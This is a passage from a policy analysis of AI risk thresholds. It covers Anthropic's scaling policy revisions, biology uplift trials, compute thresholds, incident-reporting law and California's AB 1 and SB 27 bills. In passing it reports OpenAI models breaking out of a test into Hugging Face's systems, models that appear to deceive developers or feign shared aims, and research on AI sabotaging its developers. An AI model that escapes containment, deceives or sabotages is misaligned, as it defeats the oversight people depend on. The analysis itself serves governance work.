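| Google DeepMind ("uplift level 1") | The model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with having no generative AI | Mitigations, with conditions for halting release and development |

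OpenAI also has a "Critical" level, which requires safeguards while a model is still in development. Both OpenAI and Google DeepMind compare a model with a fixed baseline instead of with its predecessor.

None of the three thresholds contains a number, so someone has to decide what counts as "significantly" or "meaningfully". Anthropic concedes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about which tests will determine this. The imagined government's 40-hour trigger is much less open to dispute, although its 160-hour danger level depends on the same kind of judgement.

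### The activation of May 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic activated its third level of protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed a low risk of helping someone build a biological or chemical weapon, although nobody had shown that the risk was high. The protections include classifiers, which are AI models that screen requests and answers for dangerous content, and exemptions for trusted users. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find ways around the safeguards, known as jailbreaks, and limits how much data can leave its systems, which makes a model's weights harder to steal. That same month, it made the security standard easier to meet by amending a footnote to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders.

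More than nine months later, in February 2026, Karnofsky said Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He had by then joined the company full-time and led a rewrite of the policy. He mentioned a well-funded randomised trial whose results were about to appear, but did not name it. He may have meant *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which is from the same month and tested the same question.

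The trial randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models or only the internet. They attempted laboratory tasks from viral reverse genetics, a way of producing a virus from a copy of its genetic material. The main measure, registered in advance, was whether a participant completed the core sequence of cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
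|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at cell culture, among those who took part for the full period | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) |

Only nine people finished the sequence, so the first row is less reassuring than it seems. The true success rate with AI could be anywhere from about a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times as high. A trial of this size would more likely than not have missed a doubling of a novice's chances, and it would have needed at least 500 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting one. The difference in cell culture is a hint that AI helped, but it narrowly missed statistical significance when the researchers included all participants, and cell culture was one of several tasks they compared.

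AI made a much clearer difference to tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that it raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5% to over 17%. The exception was a long virology exercise, on which novices with and without AI did about equally well. The researchers suspect this was because all participants received the key scientific paper, which removed the need to search the literature, where AI would have helped. The results fit the view of Anterola and colleagues that the main obstacles to a biological attack are physical, but they do not show how much a better-informed novice gains in the laboratory.

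Other companies acted before they had proof that a model had reached a threshold. Early in 2025, OpenAI judged that its deep research system, before safeguards, was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In July, it applied its High-level biological safeguards to ChatGPT agent as a precaution, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. In February 2026, it took the same approach to hacking with GPT-5.3-Codex, and gave vetted security professionals fuller access than other users. Google DeepMind has an alert level below its thresholds. When Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert level for hacking in 2025, the company sped up its work on safeguards. These responses changed the protections around the models and sometimes who could use them, but the models still went on sale.

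Companies also have to check that protections keep working once in place. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers. Anthropic then raised its rating of the chemical and biological risk, though only to "low".

### Why Anthropic dropped the promise to pause

Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. It separated what the company would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research institute GovAI, found that existing protections stayed in place. The stronger security needed to stop state-backed thieves moved to the recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic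 does not promise to follow alone.

Anthropic's official reason was that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Earlier versions of the policy had allowed for this in a footnote. The first let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", and the second let it do so if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections.

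Karnofsky's reasons had more to do with how the policy worked inside the company. He had originally imagined a single threshold that a model would cross early enough to prevent serious danger but late enough for campaigners to have a realistic chance of winning global action. The biological case suggested a wide grey zone instead, in which a company can no longer show that the risk is low but cannot convince others that it is high. He expected a company that paused in this zone to look alarmist while its competitors caught up.

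The grey zone is a good argument against making everything depend on a single threshold, but a weaker one against any rule for pausing, since a rule can specify what to do when the evidence is inconclusive. Anthropic's policy worked that way in May 2025, when doubt was enough for the company to activate the protections. The width of the zone also depends on how much testing companies pay for, and a trial with a few hundred more people would have narrowed it. But a pause is far more disruptive than a classifier, so it calls for stronger evidence.

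His second reason was that the old policy put pressure on the people judging the models. If they found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, Anthropic could have been forced to pause alone, with little visible benefit to the public. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, although he did not think the company had made any unreasonable judgements.

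Anthropic's old policy included a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and needed more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold and kept only a higher one, a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. If assessors were under the pressure that Karnofsky describes, this change relieved it. The change also came just as Anthropic was struggling to show that its models were still below the threshold it removed.

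The third reason was that Anthropic could not meet some of its goals. The higher thresholds implied protecting model weights against state-backed attackers, and the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it to a similar degree. Staff could either pursue solutions that were unlikely to work or make ordinary improvements and hope that the requirement would not apply soon. He concluded that goals drive work best when they are ambitious but achievable.

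Karnofsky considers Anthropic's old policy a partial success. He believes that the company's models resist jailbreaks for weapons-related uses better than they would have without it, because the classifiers required help from many teams with other priorities, and a public goal gave those teams a reason to cooperate. Publishing a report on the safeguards also helped, since staff knew they would have to explain any later weakening. The effect on security was more mixed, because the focus on preventing theft of model weights may have drawn effort away from routine improvements. The policy also spread, as 11 other companies adopted similar frameworks and lawmakers drew on them. Even so, Karnofsky is unsure whether the resistance to jailbreaks was worth all the effort.

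### Risk Reports and the Roadmap

Anthropic replaced the implied promise with two kinds of document. One is a Risk Report, due every three to six months, which assesses the overall danger from the company's models, including some used only internally, and explains why the company decided to go ahead. The second such report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, is 186 pages long. Its section on AI systems that might sabotage their developers presents an argument in eight linked claims, lists the ways the argument could be wrong, and includes a review by Claude.

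In February, Anthropic argued in its Risk Report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. However, the policy does not require Anthropic to delay a model after a poor review.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists dated safety goals that the company grades publicly but does not treat as binding. One goal was to build an internal method that found jailbreaks in its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for discoveries. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic set the goal in February 2026 with "moderate confidence" and a deadline of 1 January 2027, then completed it on 6 October. The company built an automated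 system and compared its results with those of the bounties it had run between April and September.

This goal is specific enough for someone to check, which improves on the vague protections the old policy attached to its higher levels. But Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and declared success. An early finish could mean that the work went well or that the target was too easy. Anthropic also reported completing two other goals by April, launching some ambitious security research projects and writing an internal report, but completing these is weak evidence that anyone is safer.

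### The dispute over broken promises

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues that people had relied on Anthropic's promise and that breaking it makes future agreements harder, both among companies and between companies and governments. He accepts that Anthropic was right to announce the change openly if it was never going to keep the promise. He wants Anthropic to describe its new goals as intentions, since it has shown that it will revise a commitment when circumstances change.

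The policy had always allowed Anthropic to amend it, so part of the dispute is about what Anthropic's staff told people. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. When a critic complained that it was unclear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Hubinger has since said he meant only that the conditions were clear, not that they would never change. Drake Thomas, another employee, prefers the new policy but thinks the company's early text and many employees' statements made the commitments seem much more ironclad than they were. He thinks this deserves criticism, and he includes himself in it.

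Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They compare three options. Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, but it would have fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, but it would have been tempted to argue that each model added little risk. They prefer the third option, which was to drop the promise and explain why. They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will weaken their promises without adding similar reports. They also think Anthropic should push harder for regulation if competition is the real problem.

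Williams and Freund make a convincing case for honesty, but they do not show that Anthropic needed to abandon every binding step. They themselves suggest less demanding ones, such as minimum staffing for the safety goals or board approval before the company releases models above a certain level of ability.

Another criticism is that AI models have already crossed the lines people would have drawn a few years ago. According to this argument, someone writing an if-then commitment in 2020 might well have called for a halt if an AI deceived its developers or pretended to share their aims. Models have since shown behaviour that at least looks like this, and development has continued. On this view, companies should now adopt the protections they would have promised then.

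Nobody made those promises in 2020, and it is easy in hindsight to invent a promise that later events would have broken. People in 2020 might also have assumed that a model able to deceive would be far more dangerous in other ways than the first deceptive models were. Still, the argument shows a real weakness in deciding late, because each surprising behaviour seems more normal once it has happened without a disaster. Chris Painter of METR raised a similar concern about version 3.0, saying that without clear thresholds, danger could build up gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm.

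### The threshold that Anthropic met in November 2026

Anthropic amended the policy four more times by July 2026. In version 3.1, it stated explicitly that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and in version 3.2 it let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, request outside reviews of Risk Reports. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

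Version 3.4 gives two ways to meet the threshold for automated AI research. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation and seems likely to lead to further acceleration. Doubling means making two years' normal progress in one, so if models normally improve ninefold a year by some measure, they would have to improve 81-fold in a year.

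Anthropic's August Risk Report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR saw a private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). The private version also said it seemed "plausible we do exceed this factor" (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from models in use in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

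No measurement could have settled whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's later estimate for October was again about twice the earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the study, interpreted the same evidence as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Outsiders have trouble judging who is right because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

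On 10 November, Anthropic declared in a filing to investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to have met it. Both statements can be true because the policy covers a doubling that the company expects as well as one it observes. Including expected doublings gives more lead time, since test results show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. It also makes the decision depend on forecasts, some of which Anthropic has kept private.

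Under the policy, Anthropic plans to respond to the threshold by keeping logs of all critical AI development work and using AI to search them for threats from people or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, tests of the models' behaviour, and Risk Reports that outsiders review. Anthropic had already completed one of the planned responses, the jailbreak-finding goal, in October. It recommends far more demanding measures for the industry at the same threshold. For example, it says a developer should be able to argue strongly that even its chief executive could not use the models to help cause a catastrophe. In the filing, Anthropic said it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied.

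Twenty days later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, and adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for research that would make future models more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), still called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but thought the industry had to slow down enough to proceed safely.

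The July policy required none of these steps. A defender of version 3.0 could say that Anthropic held back voluntarily, and a critic could reply that it also chose by how much. The amounts are modest. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of tasks AI models can complete grows by about 30% in six weeks. The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait inadequate and imagines six more generations of models before AI reaches a critical level. The waits for all six would total 84 days.

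## Triggers in AI law and government action

Anthropic set its own threshold, decided for itself when it had reached that threshold, and chose its own response. A law can settle all three matters for every company, including those that made no voluntary commitments, but it needs indicators that officials can check and courts will accept. Lawmakers have mostly relied on the computing power used to train a model and on reports of incidents.

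### Training-compute thresholds

The European Union's AI Act (2024) presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" once its developer has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. The developer then has two weeks to notify the European Commission. It must also test the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025.

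California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 with a threshold ten times as high, 10²⁶ FLOP. Any developer above it must report critical safety incidents. The heavier duties apply only to companies that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to an analysis by the California Assembly (2025). These companies must publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

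A regulator can check training compute in two ways. One starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

One way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, then by 6. The 6 is there because, for each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four when training corrects it. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the European threshold and far below the Californian one. Compute can also be estimated from the hardware. If 10,000 chips can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second and run at 40% of capacity for 90 days, they do about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations. A developer that wanted to lie would have to falsify both sets of records consistently. Developers also know the approximate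 figure before training starts, so officials can have months of warning.

SB 53 misses some of the models it was written to cover because developers keep getting more ability out of the same amount of compute. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He attributed many recent gains to better algorithms, and expected progress to speed up as AI does more of the work of improving them.

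Anthropic called the 10²⁶ threshold a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June it has recommended 10²⁵. McCandlish thinks the lower threshold could affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because he believes Anthropic trains models more efficiently. That makes the proposal look less self-serving, though outsiders can't check the comparison while other companies keep their figures secret. The lower threshold will also go out of date, because once algorithms are ten times as efficient, it will miss the same kinds of model that 10²⁶ misses now.

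How easily officials can change the threshold therefore matters about as much as where it is set. The European Commission can amend it without a new act of parliament. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk based on other evidence, such as test results or the number of users, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model poses no such risk. In California, an agency reports every year on whether the definitions need updating, but only the legislature can change them. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from an American advocacy group, criticised this arrangement when the law was two months old and called for agencies to have the power to set binding standards. McCandlish's disclosure a year later supports that criticism.

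OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token (piece of text) after the first stage of training. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of about 2.1 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would agree not to go below each successive level of loss until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

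Loss reflects improvements in algorithms as well as in compute, so it would drift more slowly. But it leaves out the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve problems. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply to Pachocki. He calls loss an excellent research tool, but says any system of limits would have to make up for its drawbacks.

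Compute thresholds can still be useful in law. In both the AI Act and SB 53, crossing the threshold mainly obliges a company to test, document and report, so a false alarm wastes some staff time. A low threshold is sensible when the response is this mild, but it needs more justification when the same number determines who may do research and what they may use, as it would under one of California's new bills.

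### Incident reports

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law counts four kinds of event:

- Someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
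- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the largest models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice from 2025, which companies can follow to show that they comply, turns that into numbers:

| Event | Deadline for a first report under the EU code |
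|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) argues that it is unclear whether this or any other incident in the past year was serious enough for SB 53 to require a report. Much of what the public knows about such events comes from companies' voluntary disclosures.

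McCandlish blames the compute threshold for leaving the Hugging Face attack outside the law, but the law's definition of an incident also excludes it. A break-in that injures nobody does not meet the loss-of-control condition, and the deception condition covers only a model that deceives its own developer. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would have solved the compute problem, but the attack still would not have counted as an incident.

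Both sets of rules also rely on individual events as triggers, which works reasonably well for a stolen model or a power cut but badly for harm made up of many small cases. The tolerance levels that Gomez and colleagues borrow from banking would address this. For example, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of a mental health crisis, and a law might require a report whenever the four-week average passed 0.08%. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so a rise to 0.09% would mean at least 160,000 more people showing these signs each week, which no rule about single incidents would detect.

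A tolerance level has weaknesses. The rate can stay at 0.07% while the number of users doubles, so the rule would also need to limit the number of users who show the signs. The company also runs the software that detects the signs, and could lower the measured rate by making that software less sensitive. Even so, a tolerance level suits this type of harm better than waiting for a death that someone can trace to a conversation.

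SB 53 tells developers when to notify the state, but it doesn't prescribe what officials should do once they receive a report. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al.), the Carnegie study of SB 53, lists the triage of incident reports among the design choices California still has to make. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, so a poor choice could spread. SB 53 also exempts the reports from California's public records law, which will make it hard for the public to judge how officials respond. There are good reasons to keep details of a security flaw private, but outsiders still need some way to tell whether officials acted.

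### The June 2026 withdrawal

The strongest action any government has taken against released AI models did not follow a published trigger. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls (rules on supplying sensitive technology to foreigners) to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July.

An executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that a licensing system exists in practice.

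The 30-day window is the main thing the public knows about the framework. No published criteria establish which test result would lead officials to object, who would decide, or what a developer could do to reverse the decision. In early November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the administration would not release details.

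The episode does show that a government can act quickly with powers it already has. The hypothetical government in the hacking example assumed it would need a new law to restrict a model, which would take months or years. But almost no other part of a complete response was visible to the public. A developer that wants to avoid the same treatment doesn't know which protections would be enough, and outsiders can't tell whether the action was justified or a false alarm. The models' return after 19 days is consistent with a repaired safeguard, a mistaken assessment or a negotiated settlement, each of which would call for a different change to the rules.

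Publishing officials' concerns in detail could help attackers, and some of the evidence may be classified. These reasons justify withholding the test tasks and perhaps the threshold, but not the procedure. The government could publish who decides, how long a restriction lasts without renewal, and what evidence ends it, without revealing anything about a model's abilities.

### California's recommendations and AB 1

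California proposed a more explicit system in November 2026. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the recommendations, which state officials prepared with four outside experts. The state would set minimum standards for AI companies instead of leaving each company to write its own, and independent testers would check models during training, development and use. Companies would prepare shutdown procedures and have them verified, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement.

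The press called the shutdown power a "kill switch", as in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Verifying the shutdown procedures in advance is at least as important as the power itself. A company can stop a model that runs only on its own computers, but if the weights have been stolen or published, an order to the company will not stop the other copies. Even a company that controls every copy may discover during an emergency that hospitals or other customers depend on the model if it has never practised a shutdown.

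On 7 December, the first day of the new legislative session, lawmakers introduced two bills that would carry out these recommendations and in places go further. Bauer-Kahan's AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would widen SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident to include losses of control like those of the summer, and cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk. A developer that reports within an hour will often be wrong about the cause, which is acceptable if the report only starts an investigation.

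AB 1 would also require developers to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally and before releasing it. State-assigned evaluators would work inside the largest developers. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that the Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders, including orders to suspend a model's training, use or release. Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026) adds that the bill treats recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk and lowers the compute threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP.

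The emergency power would improve on the June withdrawal because a statute would name the office that acts and tie its orders to critical safety incidents. Whether to issue an order would still be left to officials' judgement, and that decision could come far too late even if reports arrived promptly, as with Ebola in West Africa. A deadline for the decision would reduce that risk.

The European law, the Californian law and the two bills now differ mainly in whom they cover and how much they demand:

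| Law or bill | Training compute | Other condition | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | None | Notify the Commission; test the model and reduce its risks |
| SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | More than $500 million in revenue, for the heavier duties | Publish and follow a safety framework |
| AB 1 (proposed) | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | More than $100 million a year on frontier research, for the strictest duties | Assess risks before internal use; admit state-assigned evaluators |
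| SB 27 (proposed) | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | More than $1 billion a year on frontier research | Limit the compute and the models used for AI research |

Other senators went even further the same day with a package that would put a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

### SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act

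State senator Josh Becker's SB 27 is the most detailed attempt so far to turn measures of automated AI research into legal limits. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reviewed the bill in *Analyzing SB 27* for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has advised one of the bill's sponsors. They support the bill and think it could, quite optimistically, delay dangerous AI by about a year.

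| Provision | What the bill specifies | What it leaves blank or open |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly reports | How the developer divides its compute; what its models can do; staff surveys on how much AI speeds up their work | The method of counting compute, which each developer chooses |
| Cap on research compute | A maximum share of compute for frontier AI research, from 1 April 2027 | The percentage |
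| Waiting period for new models | A delay before the developer may use a new model in that research, from the same date | The length |
| Further limits | From July 2027, the Office of Emergency Services may slow progress in other ways or set a minimum share for safety | The size of any further limits |
| Fines | The greater of $1 million or a percentage of worldwide revenue, per violation per day | The percentage |

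The emergency office would review the cap and the waiting period every quarter, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Becker told reporters that the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving companies but did not name them.

The cap limits the share of a company's compute that goes to improving its models' capabilities. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives the example of a company that spends 66% of its compute this way. A 20% cap would immediately cut that by about 70%, and the company could use the freed compute to serve customers or do safety work. But the amount allowed under the cap would rise with the company's total compute. If the total grew to 3.3 times its original size, 20% of it would equal the original 66%. With compute doubling every year, that would take about 21 months, so the office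 would have to keep lowering the percentage to hold capabilities research at the same level.

During the waiting period, the developer may train and test the new model, sell access to it, and use it for safety and security. It may not use the model to automate frontier AI research, or use the model's output to materially improve how it builds later models. The waiting period restarts whenever the weights change, so a developer could not install an improved version under an old name.

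Anthropic's voluntary wait is 14 days, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90. If task length doubles every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, the newest models would handle tasks about 9% longer than the models used in research could after a 14-day wait, about 1.5 times as long after 60 days, and about 1.8 times as long after 90 days. The number legislators fill in will therefore largely determine whether the provision has any effect.

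In the LessWrong post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge compute caps to be about as good as deployment delays or slightly better, and would combine them. A cap slows research immediately by reducing the number of experiments, while a delay matters more once AI systems do most of the research, because the quality of the researchers then depends on which model a company may use.

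SB 27 only partly works as a trigger, meaning a threshold that sets off a response. The bill covers developers based on their spending and the size of their largest model, neither of which indicates how close AI is to improving itself. The monthly reports would supply better indicators, but the emergency office would use its judgement to change the limits rather than change them when a reported figure reached a set value. Before imposing limits, the office would also have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*.

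SB 27's cap and waiting period would work much like the standing capital buffers that many European bank regulators adopted. Both limits would apply from the start, without proof that self-improvement had begun, and would stay in place if officials did nothing. The analogy also suggests a likely weakness, since a fixed cap becomes looser as compute grows and officials would have to act to tighten it.

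### How companies could get around SB 27

Lifland and colleagues think the exemption for models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP or less is one of the bill's two main problems. Algorithms are improving so fast that a new model just under the threshold can probably outperform the larger, months-old model that the waiting period would allow. A company could do its research with a series of small new models, and the waiting period would barely slow it. It might escape the cap in the same way, or even stay out of the "very large" category, because only research on models above 10²⁵ FLOP counts towards the $1 billion. They recommend removing or revising the exemption.

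Removing it would extend the bill to small models that pose no danger by themselves. That is easier to defend in this bill than in a general law, because the spending condition would still limit coverage to a handful of companies, as long as legislators also changed how the spending is counted.

Companies can also game the bill's measure of compute, because it lets them choose whether to count high-precision or low-precision arithmetic. Suppose a company has equal numbers of two kinds of chip. Both do two units of work a second in high precision, but in low precision the newer kind does eight while the older kind still does two. If the company gives its researchers all the older chips, research takes up 50% of its compute by the high-precision count and 20% by the low-precision one. Companies with a wider mix of chips can shift their figures more, which is unfair to the others and makes the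 measurement less reliable.

As a remedy, Dean and Larsen propose that each company log every job its chips do, with the hours used, the type of chip, the user, the model and the purpose. Fixed weights would make different chips comparable. They argue that a company determined to cheat could get around basic logs, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If this means 6% of total compute, a company that reported exactly 20% could still be using 26% for research. A regulator could allow for that by setting the cap lower. Classifying the work is harder, because the same experiment may make a model both safer and more capable.

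Independent verification of the companies' reports starts on 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap, and until then the regulator has no power to audit. At METR's doubling time, the length of task models can complete would grow 32-fold in those 18 months. A developer could misreport its research share throughout this period, when the cap might matter most. Fines are a weak deterrent if few people can detect a violation. If the blank percentage ends up small, the fine of $1 million a day would come to $365 million a year for companies that each spend more than $1 billion on research.

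Outside firms are another way around the delay. A start-up could use a large developer's newest model for AI research on the day of its release, while the developer had to wait. Lifland and colleagues mainly worry that the results would reach the developer.

Even a version without loopholes might come too late. One of the AI Futures Project's forecasters sees an even chance that AI will outperform the best human AI researchers by May 2027, a month after the cap would start. His colleagues expect it later that year. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the legislature begins work in earnest on 4 January. California laws normally take effect the following January unless two thirds of each house vote to treat them as urgent, so starting the cap in April would require unusual speed and broad support.

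### The case against the bill

Capping the share of compute a company spends on research is awkward because the same cap would affect companies differently. Mowshowitz reports that an OpenAI employee who posts under the name Roon thinks AB 1 seems good and supports parts of SB 27, but is worried about caps on fractions of compute. A company with a popular chatbot could move chips from research to serving customers and earn money from them. A company with few customers would have to leave its chips idle or rent them out, even if it were equally capable and more careful. The cap could also reward a company for adding low-value products, since using more compute for customers raises the amount it may use for research.

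Opponents can also question whether California's emergency office is the right body to control the speed of research. The office mostly deals with fires, floods and earthquakes, and under SB 27 it would have to reconsider the pace of a whole industry four times a year. Mowshowitz supports the bill but would not have supported it a year earlier, because he feared officials would apply it badly or too aggressively. He changed his mind because he thinks AI self-improvement could be less than a year away. Someone who expects it in ten years, or never, has good reason to hold Mowshowitz's earlier view.

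SB 27 would not bind developers in China, so they would be free to continue, and a large lead lost in California could be hard to regain. Anthropic gave the same argument for dropping its promise to pause alone. The argument is weaker against a law that covers all the leading American companies, because they would slow down together, but it still applies.

Mowshowitz expects some critics to say that the bills protect the biggest companies from competition. This seems wrong for SB 27, which would exempt smaller developers from limits that restrict OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The objection is stronger against AB 1, because some of its duties apply to every frontier developer.

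Congress may settle the matter first. According to Newsweek, a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act would, for three years after enactment, override state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a competing federal draft, the FRONTIER Act, would instead set a national floor and also cover catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement. A single national rule would be simpler for companies and harder to avoid by moving between states. But neither draft was law when the California bills appeared, and a three-year ban on state rules would leave a long gap if Congress put nothing effective in their place.

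### Emergency plans in China and between countries

China has begun to include AI in its general emergency planning. The government's revised national emergency plan, issued in February 2025, covers AI risks alongside more familiar dangers. That April, President Xi Jinping called for systems to monitor AI, give early warning of its risks and respond to emergencies. These plans include most of the steps between a signal and an action, but they do not publicly specify numbers for them.

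China's rules for reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, are much more exact. They grade incidents by measures such as how many people's data leaked and how much money was lost, and operators of critical infrastructure have as little as an hour to report a serious one. Officials could easily apply these rules to an AI-assisted attack on a power company, but they would have more trouble with a model that had copied itself onto outside computers and not yet caused any of the harm the rules measure.

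In a 2024 statement from Venice, Chinese and Western scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety called for international agreements under which national AI safety authorities would register models, report incidents, and commit to tripwires and contingency plans. Newsweek reports that in December 2026 Microsoft also asked for coordinated protocols for serious incidents. Neither proposal has produced an agreed threshold for an international response.

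The four questions in the International Health Regulations are one possible model for AI triggers, because two yes answers require notification, regardless of how many people have died. The Hugging Face break-in was unusual, and a similar attack could easily have crossed a border, which would give two yes answers. The procedure that Gomez and colleagues tried on past AI incidents is a more elaborate alternative.

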